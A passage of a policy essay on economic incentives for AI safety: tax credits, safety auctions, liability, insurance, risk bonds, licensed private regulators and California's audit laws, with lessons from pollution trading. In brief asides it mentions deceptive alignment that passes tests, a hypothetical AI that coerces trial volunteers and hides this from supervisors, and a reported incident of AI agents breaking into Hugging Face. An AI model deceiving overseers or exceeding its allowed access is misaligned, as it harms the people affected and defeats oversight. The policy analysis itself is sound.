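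This credit depends on the product, not on what the developer spent, so a developer would gain nothing by relabelling research. It would also give foreign AI companies that want American customers a reason to seek certification. In a similar case, Arbel says, Korean appliance makers, Japanese car companies and Chinese solar manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

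However, the certificate is useful only if it reliably shows that a model meets the criteria, and this is harder to test than a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel's criteria include resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during tests while pursuing other aims. A model with that fault would be the most likely to be certified without meeting the criteria. Arbel would begin with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

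A discount also increases use. If a certified model did 20% less harm per token than the alternative, and the credit led customers to use 30% more tokens, total harm would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A tax on uncertified models would favour the same products without encouraging extra use, but it would lack the political advantage that led Arbel to choose rewards.

Customers already pay for some kinds of safety. Moreira Tomei and colleagues say that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to selling AI to large companies, and that some providers offer unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up sales. A public credit adds most where the customer would not bear the loss, such as when a model helps someone attack a third party. Certification should therefore focus on harm to third parties and leave ordinary reliability to the market.

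The government is also a large customer. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies with strong safety records priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. Procurement needs no new tax law, and officials can write detailed tests into a contract and refuse to pay for a system that fails them. Arbel cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. But purchasing promotes safety only if the buyer wants it, and a department that wanted fewer restrictions on a model could use its contracts to demand them. Rewarding companies with simpler compliance procedures could also weaken safety if inspectors look less closely as a result.

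### Royalties for safety inventions

Tax credits only partly solve the problem that rivals can copy safety work for free. A company that discovers a better method may still keep it secret, even though sharing it would make everyone safer.

Arbel proposes patents with compulsory licences. The inventor of a safety method would have to let every competitor use it on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms, at a modest royalty. If a method cost $20 million to develop and was worth $12 million to its inventor, four rivals paying $2 million each would cover the remaining $8 million.

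But a rival that already spends too little on precautions might do without the method to save the $2 million royalty. The inventor would also have trouble proving that a competitor was using its method, since developers train their models in secret. Volvo charged nothing for its seat belt, which is one reason the design spread. The government could help the method spread in the same way by paying the inventor the missing $8 million and making the method free.

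### Medals, flags and the firms that seek them

The cheapest of Arbel's proposals is a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. A public leaderboard would show which companies solved recognised safety problems first. Researchers already compete for citations and benchmark rankings, and AI companies compete for researchers, which is an assumption behind Amodei's "Race to the Top". Arbel argues that prestige is harder to game than a tax credit because a company cannot consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a leaderboard. This argument is more convincing for a medal awarded by experts than for a leaderboard, because developers can train their models to raise their ranking.

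Arbel's main precedent is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 to encourage American companies to improve their products and services. The award carries no cash prize, yet he cites an estimate that the programme's benefits were about 820 times its costs.

The estimate comes from *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (Link and Scott, 2011), a study for the federal agency that runs the award. It compared the benefits to 273 organisations that applied from 2007 to 2010 with the cost of running the programme. The journal version, *On the social value of quality* (Link and Scott, 2012), gives a range of 351 to 820, and Arbel quotes the top of that range. Link and Scott calculated the benefits from a web survey that 45 applicants answered, about one in six. Applicants who had gained a lot from the process may have been more willing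 to reply, and every applicant had cared enough about quality to enter.

Link and Scott tried to estimate what would have happened without the programme. They left out any benefits to companies that never applied, and counting those would raise the ratio of benefits to costs. The programme may well have been worth its small cost, but a survey of applicants cannot show that an award would change a company that had no interest in applying. Interest can also fade. Quality Magazine reported that critics pointed to a fall in the number of entrants since the early 1990s.

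Selection is an even bigger problem in Arbel's other example, the Voluntary Protection Programs run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Workplaces that meet the standards get a flag and a listing on OSHA's website. Arbel says their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. To enter the top tier, however, a workplace must already have a rate below the average, so the programme would show a gap even if joining it prevented no injuries. To measure its effect, OSHA would have to follow workplaces from before they joined and compare them with similar ones that stayed out.

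The same thing could happen with AI. If the developer with the largest safety team won the medal every year, the award would be accurate but might not change how developers behave.

Rewarding a company that was already careful can still make AI safer if the reward is money or contracts that help it compete. A medal would help only if it brought in customers or staff. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises an economic model of a race between developers, in which a "safety tax" is the extra cost of making a system safe. In the model, subsidising the more careful developer usually reduces the danger if its competitor sees almost no risk of disaster. If the two developers' views of the risk are closer, the effect is unclear, and in some cases the government does better to subsidise the less careful one.

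### An auction for going beyond the minimum

A certificate gives a developer no reason to improve once it has passed. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, design a reward meant to solve this problem. It works in four steps:

1. The regulator sets a minimum compliance score and announces a prize, such as a tax credit or a faster review, for models that do better than their rivals.
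2. Each developer decides whether to take part and how much to spend on compliance. This spending is its bid.
3. The regulator tests the models and bars any that score below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the higher score wins the prize.

Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get their bids back. A developer that spends $60 million on safety training has spent it whether or not it wins.

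With a minimum score and no prize, every developer that takes part spends exactly what the minimum costs, p. With the prize, the best bid is

b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where v is what the prize is worth to the developer, and F(z) is the share of participants who value it at z or less. The result is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no developer can gain by bidding differently while the others follow the formula. The bid is always above p for any developer that values the prize.

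Suppose reaching the minimum costs $50 million, and developers' values for the prize are spread evenly between zero and $40 million. A developer that values the prize at $20 million has a 50% chance of winning, so the prize is worth $10 million to it on average. It spends 50 + 10 − 5 = $55 million under the formula and expects to keep the other $5 million as profit. A developer that values the prize at $40 million spends $70 million. Developers spend about $56.7 million on average, 13% above the $50 million minimum.

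The expected profit also attracts developers that would otherwise stay away. If releasing its model were worth only $47 million, a developer would not pay $50 million to reach the minimum. With $5 million of expected profit from the prize, it would come out $2 million ahead, so it would take part.

Bornstein and colleagues ran simulations with invented distributions of developers' values. Compared with a minimum score alone, the auction raised spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by as much as 15%. They also simulated 100,000 contests in which one developer bid more or less than the formula prescribed, and on average that developer did worse in both cases. These results confirm the mathematics but are not evidence of how real AI companies would behave.

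Spending 20% more does not make a model 20% safer, because each further improvement may cost more than the last. The modelled law bans any release without approval, so a developer that does not participate releases nothing. Higher participation therefore means that more AI models reach the public, which is good for customers but not necessarily for safety.

The mechanism works only if the regulator can give each model a meaningful score. As evidence that this is practical, Bornstein and colleagues point to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies on criteria such as benchmark results and preparation for extreme risks. They also assume that a higher score always costs more, and they tested this on software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. As they raised the minority group's share of the training pictures from 5% to 50%, the gap in error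 rates between racial groups fell from about 22.6 to 9.4 on their scale. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, where more data costs more money and errors are easy to count. It provides little evidence on whether a regulator could rank two models by how likely they are to help with a biological weapon.

If the score measures safety poorly, the prize makes matters worse, because developers will compete to raise the score instead of improving safety. Arbel and Americans for Responsible Innovation both want developers to publish their safety methods, but the auction would discourage this, because a developer that helped its rivals improve would lower its own chance of winning. The regulator could reduce this conflict by giving a share of the prize to any developer whose published method the winners used.

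## The case for insurers, investors and licensed private regulators

An auction for safety needs a regulator that can score a model before anything has gone wrong. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay for the damage after an accident. If the developer in the first section's example expected to pay for all the harm it caused, it would do the testing it now skips.

Courts can apply either of two main liability rules. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. Both rules depend on the developer having enough money to pay damages.

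Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns (lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof"), so its own expected loss is only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Safeguards that cost $1 billion and halved the chance of the accident would save society $2.5 billion on average but save the developer only $250 million, so the developer would skip them.

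The developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. An emergency shutdown system that limited the damage to $100 billion would save society $4 billion on average, but the developer would go bankrupt either way.

### Weil's case for liability as the main instrument

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. He proposes charging developers for this risk after smaller accidents, while they can still pay.

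Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. He would let each participant collect another $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion.

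That sum is right only if every release of such a system leads to a lawsuit like this one. If only one release in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. If only one in fifty does, the award would have to be $100 billion, which a developer worth $50 billion cannot pay. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, although Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change that. Courts are also reluctant to uphold punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. A state cannot abolish this limit, because it comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit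 ratio would satisfy due process.

Weil would tax carbon because scientists can estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide but cannot trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He thinks the reverse is true of AI, because nobody can measure how much risk a developer's decision adds, but investigators can often trace an accident to a particular model. A jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that any regulator has to make a similar estimate earlier, before a failure has provided any evidence about the system.

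He prefers strict liability because a negligence rule would only push developers to adopt well-established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still cause a disaster. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for better methods.

### The view that liability only fills gaps

Weil was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who would use liability mostly to fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI properly. According to Weil, they doubt that courts can handle very large harms or keep up with the technology. They also worry that strict liability would hinder innovation and that irrational developers would go ahead despite the legal risk.

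They suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. It limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident and requires them to buy insurance up to that limit. Weil thinks this would be a mistake for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can take on the largest losses without much danger. Frontier AI has no comparable safety rules, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear those losses.

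Weil accepts that liability also leaves gaps. Developers may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government, however much they would owe after a theft. American court judgments may be unenforceable abroad. Courts also would not recognise some causes of harm. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI rushed out a dangerous system in response, its victims could not plausibly sue Meta.

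In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball expects AI to become as basic to the economy as phone service. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but because people use intelligence for everything, he sees no clear limit to what a developer should have foreseen. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. Lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently, because only about half the money reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

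The telephone comparison is weaker when a developer can see what its customers ask for. A phone company does not listen to calls, but Anthropic's classifiers already screen requests and block some of them. Ball also accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The victim was identifiable and investigators traced the attack to one developer, so liability could work in that case even on Ball's view.

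### When insurance makes firms more careful

Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the model. The insurer would probably be more cautious than the developer's founders, and the developer would have to pay the premium before any accident.

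But insurance can also make firms careless because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He first looks for problems that lead firms in an industry to take too little care, then considers whether insurers can correct those problems.

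Insurers have several ways to do so. They can:

- leave part of each loss with the client
- charge risky clients more
- inspect clients and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards
- refuse to pay a claim if the client broke the terms
- fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

Trout also lists cases in which insurers did badly. Some charged too little to win customers. Others failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information that could be used against them in court.

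An example shows where insurance could help most. Suppose the law makes the same $50 billion developer buy $100 billion of cover, and the developer can cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows how much this reduction would be worth to the developer on average, if premiums equal the insurer's expected payments.

| | $20 billion accident | $500 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
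| No insurance | $100 million | $250 million |
| Insurance at the same premium for every developer | Nothing | $250 million |
| Insurance at a premium that follows the risk | $100 million | $750 million |
| Value to society | $100 million | $2.5 billion |

The uninsured developer can pay for the $20 billion accident, so it already has the right incentive, and insurance can only match or worsen it. For the $500 billion accident, which the developer cannot pay for, a premium based on its risk triples its reward for being careful, but that reward is still less than a third of what that care is worth to society.

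Trout reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that insurers add little when a product harms its own customers, because those customers can go elsewhere. He thinks insurers could help more with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where market pressure is weak and people judge the risk badly. Frontier AI developers are also racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and their safety research benefits rivals. A disaster at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power's, but no company has enough incentive to protect the others from that damage.

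### Why Trout wants a single insurer

Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to form by itself. In the example, the developer would never choose to buy $100 billion of cover against a $500 billion accident, because it would pay about $1 billion a year and still go bankrupt if the accident happened. The policy would benefit only the victims. He therefore wants a law that requires cover for catastrophic risks but not for routine ones.

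He would also have the law encourage a specialised insurer with a monopoly on insuring the few largest developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers would own. He seems to be responding to failures he lists: competing insurers may cut prices until they can't afford inspections, and one that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. A single insurer would keep more of the benefit of its research. In a mutual, careful developers would also have a reason to watch careless ones, since they would share the losses. Trout would prohibit pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the risk would stay with the company.

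The mutual would need a lot of money. If four developers each paid $1 billion a year and no accident happened, it would take 25 years to collect $100 billion. Until then it would have to buy cover from other insurers or be able to demand more from its members after a disaster. Its owners might also agree to hold one another to lax safety standards, or refuse to cover a new competitor and so keep it off the market. A government that created such a monopoly would have to supervise its safety standards and its decisions about whom to admit.

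Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is in the business he recommends expanding, though he says the company did not fund his research.

### What insurers do now

Insurers today mostly avoid the catastrophic risks that interest Trout, who notes that policies typically exclude them. They have also begun to exclude some ordinary AI losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that use the broadest clause will not pay for injuries or property damage that generative AI causes.

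Other insurers sell policies for specific AI failures. The German company Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI products that perform worse than promised. Such policies may improve reliability, but customers were already prepared to pay for that. Excluding AI mistakes from a business's cover can also help a little, because it gives the business more reason to choose a careful supplier, but it does nothing for people who were never customers.

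### Bonds that pay out after an AI accident

A developer could also raise money for victims from investors. A proposal published in 2026 calls for AI risk bonds, modelled on the catastrophe bonds that insurers have used since the 1990s to spread the cost of natural disasters. The proposal is meant for today's AI systems, not for disasters that threaten humanity. It works as follows:

1. The developer defines a harmful event, such as a model repeatedly giving false answers in a setting where accuracy matters.
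2. Accredited auditors test the system and publish standard measures of its behaviour.
3. Investors buy the bond, and their money goes into an escrow account that the developer cannot spend.
4. If the event occurs, some or all of the money goes to victims. If it does not, investors get their money back with interest.

The interest rate, or yield, provides the incentive. Suppose a $100 million bond lasts a year, investors could earn 4% safely elsewhere, and they lose everything if the event occurs. To match that 4% on average, they need a yield of about 6.1% if they think the chance of the event is 2%, and about 10.6% if they think it is 6%. The safer developer would save roughly $4.5 million in interest.

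But developers could get the same saving by defining the triggering event so narrowly that it almost never happens. A clear and very narrow definition would suit investors because it makes the bond safer, so they would not demand the higher yield that supporters of the bonds expect. They would certainly dislike a vague definition, because they could not tell when they would lose their money. Victims would lose out from a narrow definition, but they do not set the price. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum definition, which supporters want to avoid because they think any official list of events would soon be out of date.

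The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, show how payment conditions can exclude a serious disaster. Payment depended partly on how far an outbreak had spread between countries. An Ebola epidemic killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018, but the bonds paid nothing for it because too few people had died in neighbouring countries.

Investors would also have trouble pricing an event that has never happened. Hurricane bond investors can consult a century of storm records, and auditors could build up a record of frequent AI errors quite quickly. But one investor might put the chance of an attack with an AI-designed weapon at 1% and another at 10%, which implies yields of about 5% and 16%. That gap is more than twice the difference between the safe and risky developers above, so yields would reflect investors' guesses more than developers' precautions.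 The bonds look more useful for compensating victims of common failures than for preventing rare disasters.

### Private regulators that compete

Insurers and investors judge safety because their own money is at risk. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments also license private companies to judge it. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would lead the regulators to invent better and cheaper methods than a government agency would.

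Ball proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit the developers that join once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

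Ball wants several licensed bodies, so that each can try its own methods. One might specialise in open-weight models and another in start-ups that build agents on top of larger companies' models. These bodies could also use AI to write tests and monitor developers. He argues that a single agency would tend to add rules over time and apply the same ones to everybody.

A developer that fears lawsuits over misuse gains from every precaution that makes them less likely, but once it has the protection of a certificate, it gains only from precautions that help it keep the certificate. This leaves the public better off if the certification standards are stricter than a court would have been, but gives the developer less reason to be careful if they are weaker.

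### Competition by leniency

Suppose one private regulator requires $10 million of testing, another requires $2 million, and both offer the same legal protection. A developer saves $8 million by choosing the more lenient one, and the stricter regulator loses a customer. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

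Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government can guard against this by checking whether each regulator achieves the required outcome. That should work for frequent problems such as scams or bad medical advice, but it would not work for rare disasters, because the government could hardly tell a strict regulator from a lenient one by their results. If the strict regulator's developers had a 0.5% chance of a disaster each year and the lenient regulator's had a 1% chance, the strict regulator would have a 97.5% chance of a clean record after five years and the lenient one 95%.

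Ball relies on the commission to supervise the private bodies. It would audit them, renew their licences periodically and revoke the licence of any that was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations. The commission would have to recognise a weak standard before an accident exposed it, so the government would still need some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply. The government could reduce the problem by assigning regulators to developers, instead of letting developers choose, and paying the regulators from a common fund. Regulators could not then win customers by being lenient, but they would also have less reason to keep costs down.

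### What California enacted

California considered a version of this idea in 2025. As introduced, Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally. This defence was broader than the one in Ball's proposal because it also covered the developer's own negligence and protected businesses that used the model.

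*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, is highly critical of the bill. In its example, a company notices serious faults in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis warns that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients, and that businesses would have reason not to look for faults in case a court later found that they had known. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier and where Ball was a fellow. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys opposed the bill.

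Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, agreed to weaken its protection for developers. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but a victim could rebut that presumption with evidence. Later versions removed the presumption and the Attorney General's role, as the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Legislators also dropped a planned state commission on AI standards before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

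As enacted, California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, independence and methods, and create procedures for suspending or removing them. An organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding.

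Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The legal reward for hiring one is small. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit that cut the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit from 50% to 40% would save the developer $10 million on average, but the law does not guarantee any reduction.

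Governor Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, which regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The law does not itself require any company to undergo an audit.

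Registered auditors must not assess their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. A person who had significant responsibility for the work under review may not audit it for 12 months after leaving the company. Auditors must describe in each report any faults they found and anything they could not examine. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the state can refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their profession's rules.

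An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later could still be tempted to please it.

The two laws leave the demand for audits to customers, courts and insurers. They create neither Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market nor Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection. An insurer could, for example, refuse to cover a developer that had not hired a designated organisation, but California's laws do not currently require developers to buy that insurance.

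## What pollution trading achieved, and under which conditions

California's audit laws are too new to judge, but governments have used pollution permit trading for more than forty years, and supporters of compute permits rely on that record. Christoph thinks AI governance is stuck where climate policy was before cap-and-trade. His main example is the European Union's carbon market. Prices there crashed early on and critics declared the market a failure, but emissions have since fallen by about 47%.

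But emissions can also fall because of a recession or a cheaper fuel. The record supports AI permits only if the trading programmes caused the results and compute resembles the pollutants for which trading worked.

### Lead in petrol

In the early 1980s the EPA began cutting the lead in American petrol to a tenth of its original level. Small refiners faced much higher costs than large ones, so in 1982 the agency let refiners trade lead credits. A refiner earned credits by using less lead than the rules allowed, and could sell them or, under later rules, save them.

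The programme limited the amount of lead in each gallon of petrol. As the magazine Resources explains, this made it a tradable performance standard rather than a cap on total lead. If the limit is one gram a gallon, a refiner that sells 100 million gallons with 0.8 grams in each can sell credits for 20 million grams to a refiner that uses 1.2 grams a gallon. If both double their sales, the total lead they may use also doubles. A similar standard for AI, such as a maximum average risk per unit of compute, would let total risk grow with the industry.

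*Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2015) reviews lead trading and six other programmes. In each year of lead trading, more than 60% of the lead that refiners added to petrol involved traded credits. The EPA estimated that trading cut the cost of meeting the limits by about 20%. Refiners could trade without getting the agency's approval each time. An earlier programme in the 1970s had required approval for each trade, and few firms traded.

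Leaded petrol left the market faster than the EPA had expected. Trading may still have delayed the end of lead, as Driesen complained, because refiners that cut early could use their saved credits in the final years, when the limits were tightest. Sales of leaded petrol would also have shrunk without trading as older cars wore out, because new cars had needed unleaded petrol since 1975 to protect their catalytic converters.

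### Sulphur dioxide and cheap coal

Congress created the best-known permit market in 1990 to reduce acid rain, which comes mainly from the sulphur dioxide that coal-fired power plants emit. The programme began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest large generating units and expanded in 2000 to about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States, under a cap of half the 1980 level. The government gave the plants free permits, mostly according to how much fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and owners paid a $2,000 fine for every ton they emitted without a permit.

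Between 1990 and 2004 the plants' emissions fell by 36%, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Almost every plant complied. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the benefits were many times the costs.

Cheaper rail freight explains part of this success. After Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, freight rates fell, and plants in the East could afford low-sulphur coal from the West. Some would have switched to it without any cap, and others could have used it to meet an ordinary emissions limit. So the low cost of the programme does not by itself show that trading worked well.

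Trading saved money, but the amount is uncertain. Economists estimate the saving by comparing what plants spent with what they would have spent to reach the same total emissions under a uniform rule. The studies that Schmalensee and Stavins cite put the saving at 15% to 90%, partly because they assume different rules for the comparison. Schmalensee and Stavins's own summary gives about $1 billion a year. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2018) estimated only about $200 million for 2002.

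More than half of the cost saving came from banking, or keeping permits for later years. Plants cut emissions early, when it was cheap, and used the banked permits once the cap tightened. An AI scheme would probably have to give up much of this benefit to stop developers from banking permits for one enormous training run.

By 2010, new regulations and court decisions had practically eliminated the market. An AI developer that paid for safety work to earn spare permits would face the same risk, since a later government could make those permits worthless.

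### The EU's carbon market

The EU launched its Emissions Trading System in 2005. By 2015 it covered roughly half of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions, from about 11,500 power plants and factories in 31 countries. At first each country proposed its own cap, and each had reason to be generous to its own industry. Nobody had good data on how much the plants emitted.

In early 2006 a permit to emit one tonne cost more than €30. Then the first verified figures showed that governments had issued about 4% more permits than firms had needed in 2005, and the price fell by half in a week. Firms could not carry permits into the next phase, so any surplus would be useless once the first phase ended. By 2007 the price had fallen to zero.

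The price recovered to over €20 in 2008 but fell again when the recession reduced industrial output. Firms also met part of their obligations with cheap credits from projects in developing countries. Schmalensee and Stavins report that a permit cost between €5 and €10 from late 2011 to 2015.

The EU then replaced the national caps with a central one that falls every year. In 2019 it opened a Market Stability Reserve, which holds permits back when firms have too many and releases them when they are scarce. If the reserve grows beyond a threshold, the EU cancels the excess. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled 3.2 billion permits, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026). In April 2026 analysts at S&P Global expected the permit price to average €68 in the second quarter and €72 in the third.

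Governments are now loosening some of these rules. In October 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million permits, as Kefeli (2026) reports in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*. A July proposal would also slow the cap's decline after 2030.

The European Commission credits the system with halving emissions in the sectors it covers, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). Emissions fell by 5% in 2024 and another 1.3% in 2025, but part of the 2025 drop came from factories making less. Emissions from German heavy industry fell by about 5% that year, primarily because production fell, according to the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. The Commission linked part of the wider industrial decline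 to weak activity in construction and other sectors, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* (2026).

Better evidence comes from studies that compare firms inside the system with similar firms outside it. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for French manufacturers and found that the system led firms to cut emissions by 14% to 16% in its early years, with no detectable loss of output. The firms invested in cleaner production rather than simply moving the work elsewhere.

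*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets, and found that at least 17 of these policies had also reduced emissions substantially. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

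These effects are real but much smaller than the headline figure. Suppose emissions fell from 100 to 50, and the system made them 15% lower than they would otherwise have been. Without it, emissions would have fallen to about 59, so the system caused about 9 points of the 50-point fall. Its share has probably grown since the price rose to around €70, but recession, cheap gas and subsidies for renewable energy caused much of the remaining fall.

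Christoph regards the EU's early trouble as fixable, and regulators did fix it, but the reserve came 14 years after the launch. He gives AI governance only two or three years to act. A regulator could avoid the EU's first mistake by making developers report their compute for a year or two before it sets a cap.

The EU's experience also shows how a cap can offset the effect of other policies. If a government subsidises wind farms, power companies need fewer permits, and factories can buy the spare ones and emit more. Total emissions stay the same unless the government also removes permits. Similarly, if AI training were under a fixed cap, ordering one developer to train less would free its permits for another developer to use.

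### The price spike in Los Angeles

Southern California's air quality agency launched the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, in 1993. The programme limited nitrogen oxides, and from 1994 sulphur dioxide, at about 350 power plants and factories in the Los Angeles area. The two caps fell each year towards a total cut of 70% by 2003. But the agency had based the free permits on each firm's peak production, so until 2000 firms held 40% to 60% more permits than they needed. They could not save the surplus for later.

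During California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, local power plants had to run much harder and emitted more than their permits allowed. The price of a permit for one ton of nitrogen oxides rose from $500 to $1,000 before the crisis to more than $60,000, and the agency temporarily took the affected plants out of the programme. All of them had rejoined by 2007.

RECLAIM still reduced pollution. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) compared its plants with similar Californian plants under ordinary rules and found emissions about 20% lower at the RECLAIM plants. But in 2017 the agency decided to wind the market down and return to equipment-based rules.

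Compute permit prices could spike in a similar way. In the earlier example, a permit for 10^24 FLOP cost $100,000, and renting the chips to do the computing cost about $1.4 million. If the permit price rose sixtyfold, to $6 million, the permit would cost more than four times as much as the computing. Developers would demand a suspension, most likely while racing to match a rival's new model, which is when the cap would matter most.

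A carbon market run by nine northeastern states limits such swings by setting a minimum price at its auctions and selling extra permits from a reserve when the price gets too high. The minimum kept the price above zero when recession and cheap gas had left the cap with no effect. A reserve of permits for AI compute would also steady prices, but only by allowing more compute when competition is most intense.

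### Credits for cuts that nobody can check

Some permit markets accept offsets, which are credits for emission reductions outside the capped industries. A landowner might earn them by promising not to fell a forest. To check whether the promise reduced emissions, an inspector would have to know whether the landowner would otherwise have felled the forest. The landowner earns more by exaggerating how much they would have felled, and the buyer has little reason to object, because the regulator accepts a credit whether or not it reflects a real reduction.

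Weisbach cites plausible claims of fraud and systematic over-crediting in forest projects. The evidence on carbon credits more broadly is no better. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of more than 2,000 projects and estimated that fewer than 16% of their credits represented real emission reductions.

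Credits can encourage the harm they are meant to reduce. Some factories that make a refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under a United Nations programme, they earned credits for destroying it, which were worth so much that factories had a reason to produce more of the gas. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. It could still buy other foreign credits under the Commission's July 2026 proposal, up to 260 million tonnes' worth, to help meet its targets for 2036 to 2040, as van Thuyne (2026) explains in *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System*.

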